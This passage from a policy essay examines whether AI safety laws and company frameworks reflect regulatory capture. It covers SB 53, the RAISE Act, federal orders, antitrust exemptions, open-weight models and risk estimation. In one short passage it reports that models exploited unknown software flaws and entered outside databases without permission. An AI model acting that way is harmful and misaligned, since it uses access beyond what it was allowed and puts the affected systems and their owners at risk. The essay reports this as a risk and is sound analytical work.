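The drafts of SB 53 provide more direct evidence of influence than the match with Anthropic's letter. The version that the committee recommended in July 2025 would have required companies to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what they did in response, and to undergo yearly outside audits from 2030. By September the bill no longer required audits, and companies had to summarise the results of risk assessments instead of disclosing when a model crossed a threshold.

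The legislature made the audit change and a dozen others "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, withdrew the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covered, and made assessments of internal use confidential. At least one change made the law stricter, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 casualties to more than 50.

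Industry pressure is the documented reason for these cuts, which supports premise 3 for the parts of the law they affected. The audit requirement is the best example. The legislature dropped it in response to opposition, although the committee noted that it had matched the emphasis on independent evaluation from the working group, a public expert body.

It is harder to say which developers were responsible. The registered opponents were mostly business groups, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce, and no frontier developer was registered under its own name. Three of the groups wanted further amendments after the cuts, complaining that the bill did not cover dangerous models from small companies, that quarterly reports were unnecessary, and that a $1 million penalty was excessive for a paperwork error.

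Industry influence also does not explain the whole bill. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and its supporters included labour unions and many AI safety organisations. Wiener had already had one bill vetoed, so he had reason to follow the working group's approach regardless of Anthropic's position.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

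Most of the final text of New York's RAISE Act comes from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to replace the whole bill with California's law or veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that kept a few of the original provisions. Hochul's stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That reason does not fully explain the choice of California's law, which has detailed definitions but is not specific about what a framework should contain.

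The table compares California's law with the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Capability thresholds | The company's own | The company's own |
| Level of detail | "Describes" how the company approaches each subject | "Describes in detail" how it handles each subject |
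| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
| Public body | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

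The clause on thresholds matches California's almost word for word, as does the finding that credits the major developers with establishing frameworks as best practice. The original bill provided for penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. It also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, which the final version omits.

New York's most important addition is the new office, which can write rules to implement the Act. It may also consider requiring companies to provide more information, such as copies of their frameworks or details of what happened after an incident. The examples in the Act all concern reporting and publication, so the office probably could not order a company to adopt a particular threshold, though it might be able to demand a fuller explanation of the one the company chose.

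Companies may have influenced New York's law mainly through California's. When Hochul adopted California's text, she also adopted the compromises in it. New York legislators could therefore have voted for a penalty that California had reduced to satisfy business groups, even if no lobbyist had ever contacted them.

### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November 2026, examines how to carry out laws like SB 53. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stricter rules. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies are supposed to verify what the companies report.

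The study finds that the reasons for verification grew stronger during the year. Risks that were hypothetical when the law passed became documented concerns, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The study predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious.

California still has to settle several basic matters:

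- which companies the law should cover;
- how much detail a framework should contain;
- how officials should sort reports of incidents and decide which ones need attention.

How much detail officials require about a threshold matters most for the capture argument. If they accept a general description, a company can keep the freedom it had under a voluntary policy. The company's promise becomes much easier to enforce if officials insist on enough detail for an outsider to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The law requires a company's framework to describe its approach, which could reasonably be read as requiring either level of detail.

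Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call the law a "critical first step" that should not be the last. Their verdict is fairly sympathetic, and some of the study's contributors had a stake in the approach. Cuéllar, who had co-led the governor's working group, helped write the study and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has moved to OpenAI, and Michael Chen, another contributor, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

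The study discloses these moves and states that the work was finished beforehand. The moves show how few people have this expertise and how readily those people go between the companies, the research institutes that assess the rules and the agencies that apply them. They don't prove that anyone's judgement was compromised.

### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could displace the state laws altogether. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to propose a national framework. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

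Neither the moratorium nor the order set a capability threshold. If pre-emption succeeded and no federal standard replaced the state laws, the companies' frameworks would again be voluntary in the United States unless another law required them.

The companies have generally preferred federal rules. OpenAI argued mainly for them in its 2024 letter. Anthropic wrote in its letter on SB 53 that it would also prefer federal action, but that AI would keep advancing before there was a consensus in Washington. Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern AI* that by August 2026 OpenAI was backing "compatible" state laws that could eventually form the basis of a national framework. If that happened, a federal law might adopt California's approach, including the companies' own thresholds.

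### The order, the accord and Amodei's plan

In June 2026, another executive order set out a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Officials also asked OpenAI that month to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and it did. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

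The order therefore gives officials access to models without adopting company thresholds or setting public ones. Officials must have had some idea of what made Anthropic's models too dangerous to leave on the market, but in early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release details of the testing framework. This fits poorly with the claim that companies write the rules, since Anthropic has one of the most elaborate published frameworks and still lost control of its release for almost three weeks, under a standard that nobody outside the government could read.

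The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported the accord's first firm dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps set no capability thresholds. Until the minimum standards arrive, the obvious standard for auditors to use is the company's own framework. The accord would bring back the outside audits that California and New York dropped, but the law would not require them.

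Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His plan for legislation, published in November, would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training it considers too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

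With the power to block training, a public authority would decide when the risk is too high, even if it used a company's definition of the danger. In that respect the plan is closer to a public threshold than any of the American measures above. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, responded to the plan with an accusation of "regulatory capture".

The plan also departs from Anthropic's position in July 2024, when it asked California to remove most enforcement that would apply before harm had occurred. The change may look less opportunistic because the company had left room for it. In August 2024, Amodei wrote to Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. His plan appeared a little over two years later.

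### How much the companies supplied

State legislators based the form of their laws largely on company practice, as they acknowledge in their findings. They wrote none of the companies' capability thresholds into the laws because they left each company to set its own, along with its response to each one. Premise 2 therefore holds for the two states in the sense that their laws give legal force to whatever the companies have written, including later revisions.

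Legislators and their advisers wrote the computing and revenue tests that determine which companies must publish a framework. They also wrote the definition of catastrophe, the reporting deadlines, the whistleblower rules and the penalties for companies that ignore their frameworks. The companies write their own capability thresholds and response plans, which determine how dangerous a model can become before its developer has to act.

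The federal measures draw much less on company frameworks. The June order and the September accord contain no thresholds, and the government's most forceful act, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, did not depend on any company's plan.

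## The claim that the rules shut out competitors

Complying with a law that requires a frontier safety framework costs less for a company that already has one than for a newcomer that has never written one. Critics argue that the EU's Code of Practice and the Californian and New York laws are therefore barriers to entry that burden new or small competitors more than established firms. This is premise 4a of the capture argument, which holds only if the rules keep capable rivals out and the public gains too little safety in return.

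### How a safety rule can help a large company

Some compliance costs, such as paying lawyers to read the law and staff to write the framework, are about the same for companies of any size. If this work cost $10 million a year (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. The expense would barely affect the larger company, but the smaller one would have to charge more, earn less or cut something else, such as research.

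A large company might support the rule for that reason, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. But it has to pay the $10 million too, so the strategy is profitable only if the company gains more than that from weaker competition.

Other costs grow with the business, such as the computing power that OpenAI uses to monitor its models. A company with a tenth of the work would need about a tenth of the monitoring, so costs like this give large companies much less of an advantage.

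Large companies rarely ask openly for protection from competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" explains how they can get it anyway. He named it after laws in the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when shops couldn't sell it. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers and Baptists never had to speak to each other.

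The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that some companies share their concerns, but argues that the resulting rules still favour large companies.

The theory explains how a self-interested company can find allies, but it doesn't show whether the rule they support is bad, since the Baptists may be right about the danger. It also applies to opponents of regulation, because investors who would profit from fewer rules have sincere allies among people who distrust government.

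### Is AI safety especially prone to capture?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety is prone to regulatory capture. The R Street Institute reaches the same conclusion. It argues that officials know much less about the models than the companies do, and that public fear of AI gives legislators a reason to act and makes a company's support for strict rules look public-spirited. It adds that large companies have already organised politically, while start-ups that don't exist yet have no lobbyists.

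Established developers also have a motive, because they are under heavy competitive pressure and would benefit from a rule that slowed their rivals down. The institute says quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80% since 2023. The technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind.

These are good reasons to look for capture, but they are not evidence that it has happened. Carpenter and Moss's warning about motives applies here. Aviation and medicine also have anxious customers, well-organised companies and regulators who depend on industry expertise, yet few people conclude that aircraft need no safety rules.

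The same conditions could equally produce rules that are too weak. A well-informed, well-organised industry can use those advantages to get a costly requirement removed, as business groups did with the audits in California's SB 53. The argument therefore gives little reason to favour premise 4a over premise 4b.

The institute's preferred remedy is private governance, in which competing private bodies write and enforce the rules. It expects evaluators who approve bad models to lose credibility and customers. This could work for defects that customers notice. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because most of the victims would not be customers of the developer or the evaluator. Company frameworks are already a form of private governance, and the developers control them.

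### What the accusers object to

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI and cryptocurrency czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

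The dispute was about state laws. 404 Media traced it to Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year moratorium on such laws and its support for SB 53. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". The dispute involved capability thresholds only indirectly, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs.

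Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts, and then on X. Kahn (2026) describes his argument in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. This time Sacks objected to a federal agency that would approve models. He compared it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the office where Americans get their driving licences, and predicted that it would create long queues for testing and give China an advantage. The investor Gavin Baker, a guest on the podcast, instead complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry.

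In September, Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". His position, as given in the title of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, is that he accepts voluntary frameworks but objects to making them compulsory. In November, he also called Amodei's plan for federal legislation "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic.

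The table separates the main accusations by target, including two from the antitrust dispute discussed below.

| Accuser | Main target | Link to capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, October 2025 | State laws | SB 53 makes large developers publish their own |
| Sacks, August 2026 | A federal licensing agency | The agency might set public ones |
| Baker, August 2026 | Warnings about risk | None |
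| Aidan Gomez of Cohere, September 2026 | Safety standards set jointly by the largest developers | The companies might agree on shared ones |
| Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, September 2026 | New regulation combined with an antitrust exemption | None directly |
| Sacks, November 2026 | Amodei's plan for legislation | The government could block training it considers too risky |

These accusers all object mainly to public authorities gaining power over developers or large developers gaining power over small ones, not to the thresholds companies set for themselves.

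Many of the people involved have something to gain. Sacks is a venture capitalist who served an administration that wanted to displace the state laws Anthropic had supported. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's 2025 attack in one word. Anthropic's best-known defender was the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm Greylock owns a stake in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

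Anthropic has the most at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to go public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that stricter regulation would probably "entrench Anthropic while systematically undermining its competitors". These are good reasons to check what Anthropic proposes, which is easier than working out what Amodei privately wants.

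### Amodei's reply and who the rules cover

Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic's proposals burden companies like his and spare smaller ones. He pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He told KQED that the company did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

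He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. That argument applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, which bring Anthropic revenue, but not to those that train competing models, which take revenue away.

In August 2026, Amodei claimed more broadly on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He also said that both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, which can be checked against the bills' criteria for which companies they cover.

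| Rule or proposal | Computing used in training | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ operations (presumed) | None |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Above 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, duty to have a framework | Above 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Above 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

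Amodei is mostly right about SB 53. A small company that trains ordinary models has no duties under it, and neither does a start-up that builds on someone else's model. But "completely exempt" is too strong, because a company with little revenue still has the law's lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, if it trains a model above the computing threshold.

The history of the exemption also counts against the simple version of the charge. When the legislature raised SB 53's revenue threshold, it freed more companies from the main duties. Some business groups complained that the bill left out small companies' dangerous models. That complaint could be sincere, since a small company can build a dangerous model, but one would also expect it from someone trying to burden small rivals. Anthropic took the opposite position.

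The exemption may not protect a successful challenger for long. Anthropic's revenue, projected over a full year, was $1 billion in early 2025, $7 billion that October and $65 billion by August 2026. A start-up growing that fast would pass the $500 million limit early on, but by then it could more easily afford the paperwork.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply more widely than the state laws. Its computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and its research test would cover a start-up that had spent more than $1 billion before selling anything. Such a company would not be small, but it is the kind of newcomer that might threaten Anthropic.

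Amodei's point about speed is also partly convincing. He wants tougher tests for the most advanced models than for those behind them, and would limit the pace of the best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". That would help a challenger close the gap, but once it caught up, the same limits would apply to it. The rule would therefore make it easier to catch the leaders than to overtake them.

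The EU's rules fit the accusation better because they apply regardless of a company's revenue. The maximum fine is at least €15 million even for small companies, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of that. But officials can fine less than the maximum, and the French developer Mistral signed the Code despite being much smaller than its American rivals.

### What compliance costs

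The accusers could make a much stronger case by showing what it costs to comply with the rules. In the statements described here, Sacks and the other accusers give no estimate, and neither does Amodei in his replies. Without a figure for SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Code, nobody can say how many potential competitors the cost would deter.

It is possible to say what a company would be paying for. The Decoder lists the duties in Anthropic's 2026 proposal, which are heavier than California's. A developer would have to:

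- publish a safety framework, and documents describing its high-risk models;
- issue a risk report at least every six months;
- report serious incidents within 15 days;
- hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it;
- meet security requirements for its model weights and infrastructure.

Writing the reports takes a small team. Security could cost much more, because a developer has to protect its weights against well-funded attackers, including governments. A careful company would presumably pay for much of that security anyway, so only the spending beyond that counts as a cost of the rule.

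The illustrative $10 million is 10% of the cost of a $100 million training run for a frontier model and 1% of the cost of a $1 billion run. A company that can raise $1 billion for computing power is unlikely to give up over another $10 million. Delay could matter more, because a start-up that must wait months for approval has to keep paying its staff before it can sell the new model, and it has less money in reserve than Google. This objection applies to licensing but not to California's SB 53, which requires no approval.

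Wei and colleagues interviewed people in early 2024, before any of these rules were in force, and few of them mentioned competition. One considered regulatory barriers to entry irrelevant compared with the billions of dollars that training runs cost. Another thought large companies might want the law to impose their existing practices on rivals.

Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that competition could otherwise push developers to cut their safety programmes. This comes close to using rules to shut out competitors, because the company in effect wanted its rivals to bear costs that it already bore. But SB 53's main duties fall on rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can easily afford them. The law also lets each company write its own thresholds and response plans, so Anthropic cannot use it to impose the details of its own policy.

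Kahn accepts that regulation favours large companies to some extent but argues that the public can still be better off. His example is San Francisco, where restaurants must follow food safety and labour laws. Chains probably find this easier than family businesses, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that a rule can burden small firms more and still leave plenty of competition. The comparison is imperfect, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and we don't know how many restaurants there would be without the rules.

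### The request for an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some legal experts think it would prohibit AI companies from pausing development together. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some kinds of safety cooperation between AI developers from this law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a larger bill.

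In September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" their cooperation, through a standards body or by issuing waivers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the idea "a cartel by another name" and objected that the dominant companies would define the safety standards for everyone else.

Gomez has a commercial interest too. Fortune (2026) reported that Cohere was acquiring the German developer Aleph Alpha to build a transatlantic AI company and seeking partners in other "middle power" countries. Cohere's published safety policy was one of the three in METR's comparison that had no capability thresholds. If the largest developers made thresholds part of a common standard, Cohere would have to do work that those developers had already done.

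Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a federal antitrust agency, is not a competitor of the AI companies. He said companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar complaint to the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

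An agreement to slow down could harm customers without keeping anyone out of the market. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports roughly this claim in a lawsuit, which alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that paying subscribers may have suffered. Competitors outside such an agreement would normally benefit, because they could keep developing AI while the leaders slowed down.

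The agreement would become a barrier to entry if it also bound outsiders. For example, the leading developers might agree not to train models above a certain capability threshold, and then persuade the government to apply it to everyone. A newcomer would have to stop at a threshold its competitors had chosen. This is why the combination worries Ferguson more than the exemption alone. The rule could still be a good one if the danger above the threshold were real, but the companies that profit from the threshold would be a poor choice to set it.

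The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said he did not expect to need a waiver and pointed out that airlines can already share sensitive information for safety reasons. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding among engineers was lawful because it protected the public. The answers are anonymous and come from a business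 lobby's publication, but they suggest that an exemption would need a better justification than the companies' good intentions.

The request would become capture if the companies obtained an exemption and the public lost more from weaker competition than it gained in safety.

### Open-weight developers

The accusation is most plausible when the competitors are companies that publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and train it further. This makes such models cheap and adaptable, but it also prevents the developer from carrying out many of the response plans in company frameworks.

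| Response plan | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Still possible, but too late to prevent the release |
| Filtering dangerous requests | Users can run the model without the filter |
| Training the model to refuse | Users can train the refusals away |
| Limiting access to trusted users | Impossible |
| Monitoring use | Very difficult, because the model runs on other people's computers |
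| Protecting the weights from theft | Pointless |
| Withdrawing the model | Impossible, because copies remain |

OpenAI's release of Astra depended on monitoring its use and limiting who got the advanced cyber abilities first. A developer that published the weights of an equally capable model could have done neither. For a model above a dangerous threshold, the main response plan left is to withhold the weights. A rule could therefore stop open releases at that level without mentioning open weights.

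In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies urged the US government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI soon joined them, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Sacks and others accused the company of using safety to defend its business. In November, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that large American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial advantage.

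The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta has published the weights of its own models. Google and OpenAI sell closed models, so their signatures count somewhat against the idea that every closed developer wants to suppress open ones, though signing a letter requires little of a company.

Writing for Anthropic, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He conceded that banning Chinese open models would protect American companies from competition, and argued that it would do little about misuse, because criminals would ignore it. He proposed three other measures:

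- stricter controls on selling advanced chips to China;
- action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one;
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The first two would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and neither has anything to do with capability thresholds. Anthropic does give up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, but the commercial benefit of slowing Chinese developers could be much larger.

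Thresholds matter when testing is compulsory. The same tests would formally apply to open and closed models, but a closed developer that failed could add filters and monitoring and try again, while an open-weight developer would have fewer ways to pass. Anthropic mentions research on training methods that might make open models safer. If that research succeeds, it could narrow the difference.

Whether this would harm the public depends on how dangerous the excluded models are. The companies argued in their letter that open models help people build safeguards and defend themselves. Amodei doubts that this holds for biology. He fears that an attacker with a capable model could quickly produce a dangerous virus, while vaccines and other defences would take years. If he is right about a particular model, keeping its weights private benefits the public even though it also helps Anthropic. Otherwise,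 people lose a cheap alternative without becoming any safer.

The enacted rules restrict open-weight developers to very different degrees. In California, a developer can write a framework that allows it to publish the weights of any model it considers safe enough. The EU's Code is harder for open-weight developers to meet, because a signatory must show that its safeguards hold up under attack and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Amodei's proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would go furthest, because they would let the government block a release after outside testing. Premise 4a therefore applies more strongly to what Anthropic now recommends than to the state law it helped to pass.

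## The claim that the frameworks keep regulation weak

California's law requires so little of most companies that it is a poor way to shut out competitors. Other critics object to it for requiring so little. They hold premise 4b, that the rules are too weak to protect the public and that the companies' influence made them so. Companies could have kept the rules weak by getting legislators to copy their frameworks, or by forestalling, in which voluntary measures make binding rules seem unnecessary or premature.

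### Rigorous enough to trust, too immature for law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give a detailed account of how forestalling might work. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that companies can lower what a law costs them either by avoiding it or by getting it changed. Makers of file-sharing software tried avoidance, designing their networks so that copyright law was hard to apply to them. Wu thought of change mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that a safety technology can have the same effect as lobbying, and one of their examples is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

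1. Companies present their tests as rigorous. Anthropic described test results as "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI wrote of investing in "science-backed" tests that rarely miss a dangerous capability or raise a false alarm.
2. If the tests are that good, a voluntary if-then commitment looks like adequate protection, because the company will know when a model crosses a threshold.
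3. The same companies call the science of testing "nascent". OpenAI did so in 2023, when it urged governments to help the science mature. Dario Amodei did so in 2024, in a letter on California's SB 1047, calling it "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
4. Companies, universities and government institutes therefore do more research on tests.
5. The research makes the tests look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for voluntary commitments. Legislation keeps waiting for the science.

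Yew and Judge call this "backburning", after the firefighting technique of deliberately burning a strip of land to stop a larger fire. Even if nobody planned it and every statement in the loop were sincere, the companies would still end up with voluntary rules.

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also help to finance the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants for technical research on the risks of frontier models. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which earned their money from the banks whose bonds they rated. Readers therefore have good reason to ask who paid for a study, though company funding doesn't make its findings wrong.

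The claim is weakest on causation, because Yew and Judge quote what companies told officials but identify no official who delayed or dropped a rule as a result. They also concede that the technologies may protect people and that the companies' descriptions of them may be accurate. A framework could therefore make today's models safer while also making a law less likely.

The two descriptions of testing conflict less than they seem to. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test clearly has the ability, however young the science is, but a model that fails may have it too if the testers didn't find the right way to prompt it. A company can therefore sensibly act on a positive result while admitting that its tests are immature. It can also replace a bad test within weeks, while a legislature might need years to change one written into statute.

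This defence fails when a company wants to release a model without stricter safeguards. The company must then conclude that the model has not reached the threshold, and immature tests support that conclusion least well. If the tests are too weak for a legislator to rely on here, they are too weak for the company too. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic reasonably dealt with this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. But a law could contain the same rule without naming any test, so immature science is a much weaker reason to have no statute than to keep particular tests out of one.

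By February 2026 Anthropic had become less confident in its tests and described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly come close to a threshold but nobody can say whether it has crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

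### Did the frameworks delay any law?

In Britain, a voluntary arrangement may have taken the place of a law that officials would otherwise have passed. In 2023 the government set up an institute to test the leading developers' models, but the institute depends on the companies' consent. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that it cannot demand access to a model or block a release. By early 2026 Parliament had not passed the bill that would make testing compulsory. Yew and Judge add that the institute often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether a company acted on them. Neither study shows that ministers put off the bill because of the voluntary arrangement.

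The case is weaker for the US federal government. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked earlier federal AI safety requirements, and Anthropic blames slow progress on a political climate that favours growth and competitiveness. A government that dislikes regulation does not need company frameworks as an excuse to avoid it. David Sacks, who accepts voluntary frameworks but not compulsory ones, would presumably oppose binding rules even if the frameworks did not exist.

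The frameworks did not prevent legislation in the EU, California or New York, which all passed laws after the frameworks appeared. The evidence better fits the more modest claim that the frameworks made those laws less ambitious. In his letter, Amodei asked California to let companies write their own safety plans, saying that the science was still immature, and California later passed a law that does so.

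### What the frameworks leave out

Critics say that the frameworks lack penalties, outside verification and a publicly chosen level of acceptable risk. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, focuses on the level of risk. It reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, though the series presents its authors' own views.

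They compare AI developers with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades:

- Oil companies often separate "known" risks, which managers have formally accepted or made a plan for, from "unknown" ones. When they investigate an accident or a near miss, they try to turn unknown risks into known ones.
- The operator of a nuclear plant needs a deep understanding of the plant and enough backup systems to recover from several unprecedented failures at once.
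- NASA frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop.

None of the five frameworks gave any probabilities or stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate its chances of failing to foresee, detect, or control a dangerous ability. A company can do well at every step and still leave a large risk. If a hypothetical company foresees 90% of the dangerous abilities its models will develop, detects 90% of those, and has safeguards that work against 90% of the ones it detects, it controls about 73% of the total (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and fails to control the other 27%.

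The frameworks are also worded with more certainty than the tests allow. Anthropic wrote in one version that its basic safeguards were "appropriate for all of our current models". Collman and colleagues would add "we believe" to that claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's 2025 framework covers only specific, measurable threats, so it leaves out any danger that nobody has learned to measure.

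The comparison with NASA is limited because engineers can test a valve until it breaks and look up how often similar valves have failed, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. An AI developer's figure would be closer to a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but argue that publishing the guess at least lets other people challenge the reasoning. They already consider extinction-level disasters very likely, and expect honest figures to show that developers should stop.

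Premise 4b holds only if governments could have adopted a stronger rule, and a duty to estimate risk is one such rule. The EU's Code of Practice already makes signatories estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, while California lets a company describe its approach without any estimate. Neither sets a public limit on risk. Since rewriting its framework in February 2026, Anthropic has promised Risk Reports every three to six months, which include an overall assessment of risk and an explanation of why the benefits justify it. These reports address part of the criticism, although Anthropic still decides how much risk is too much.

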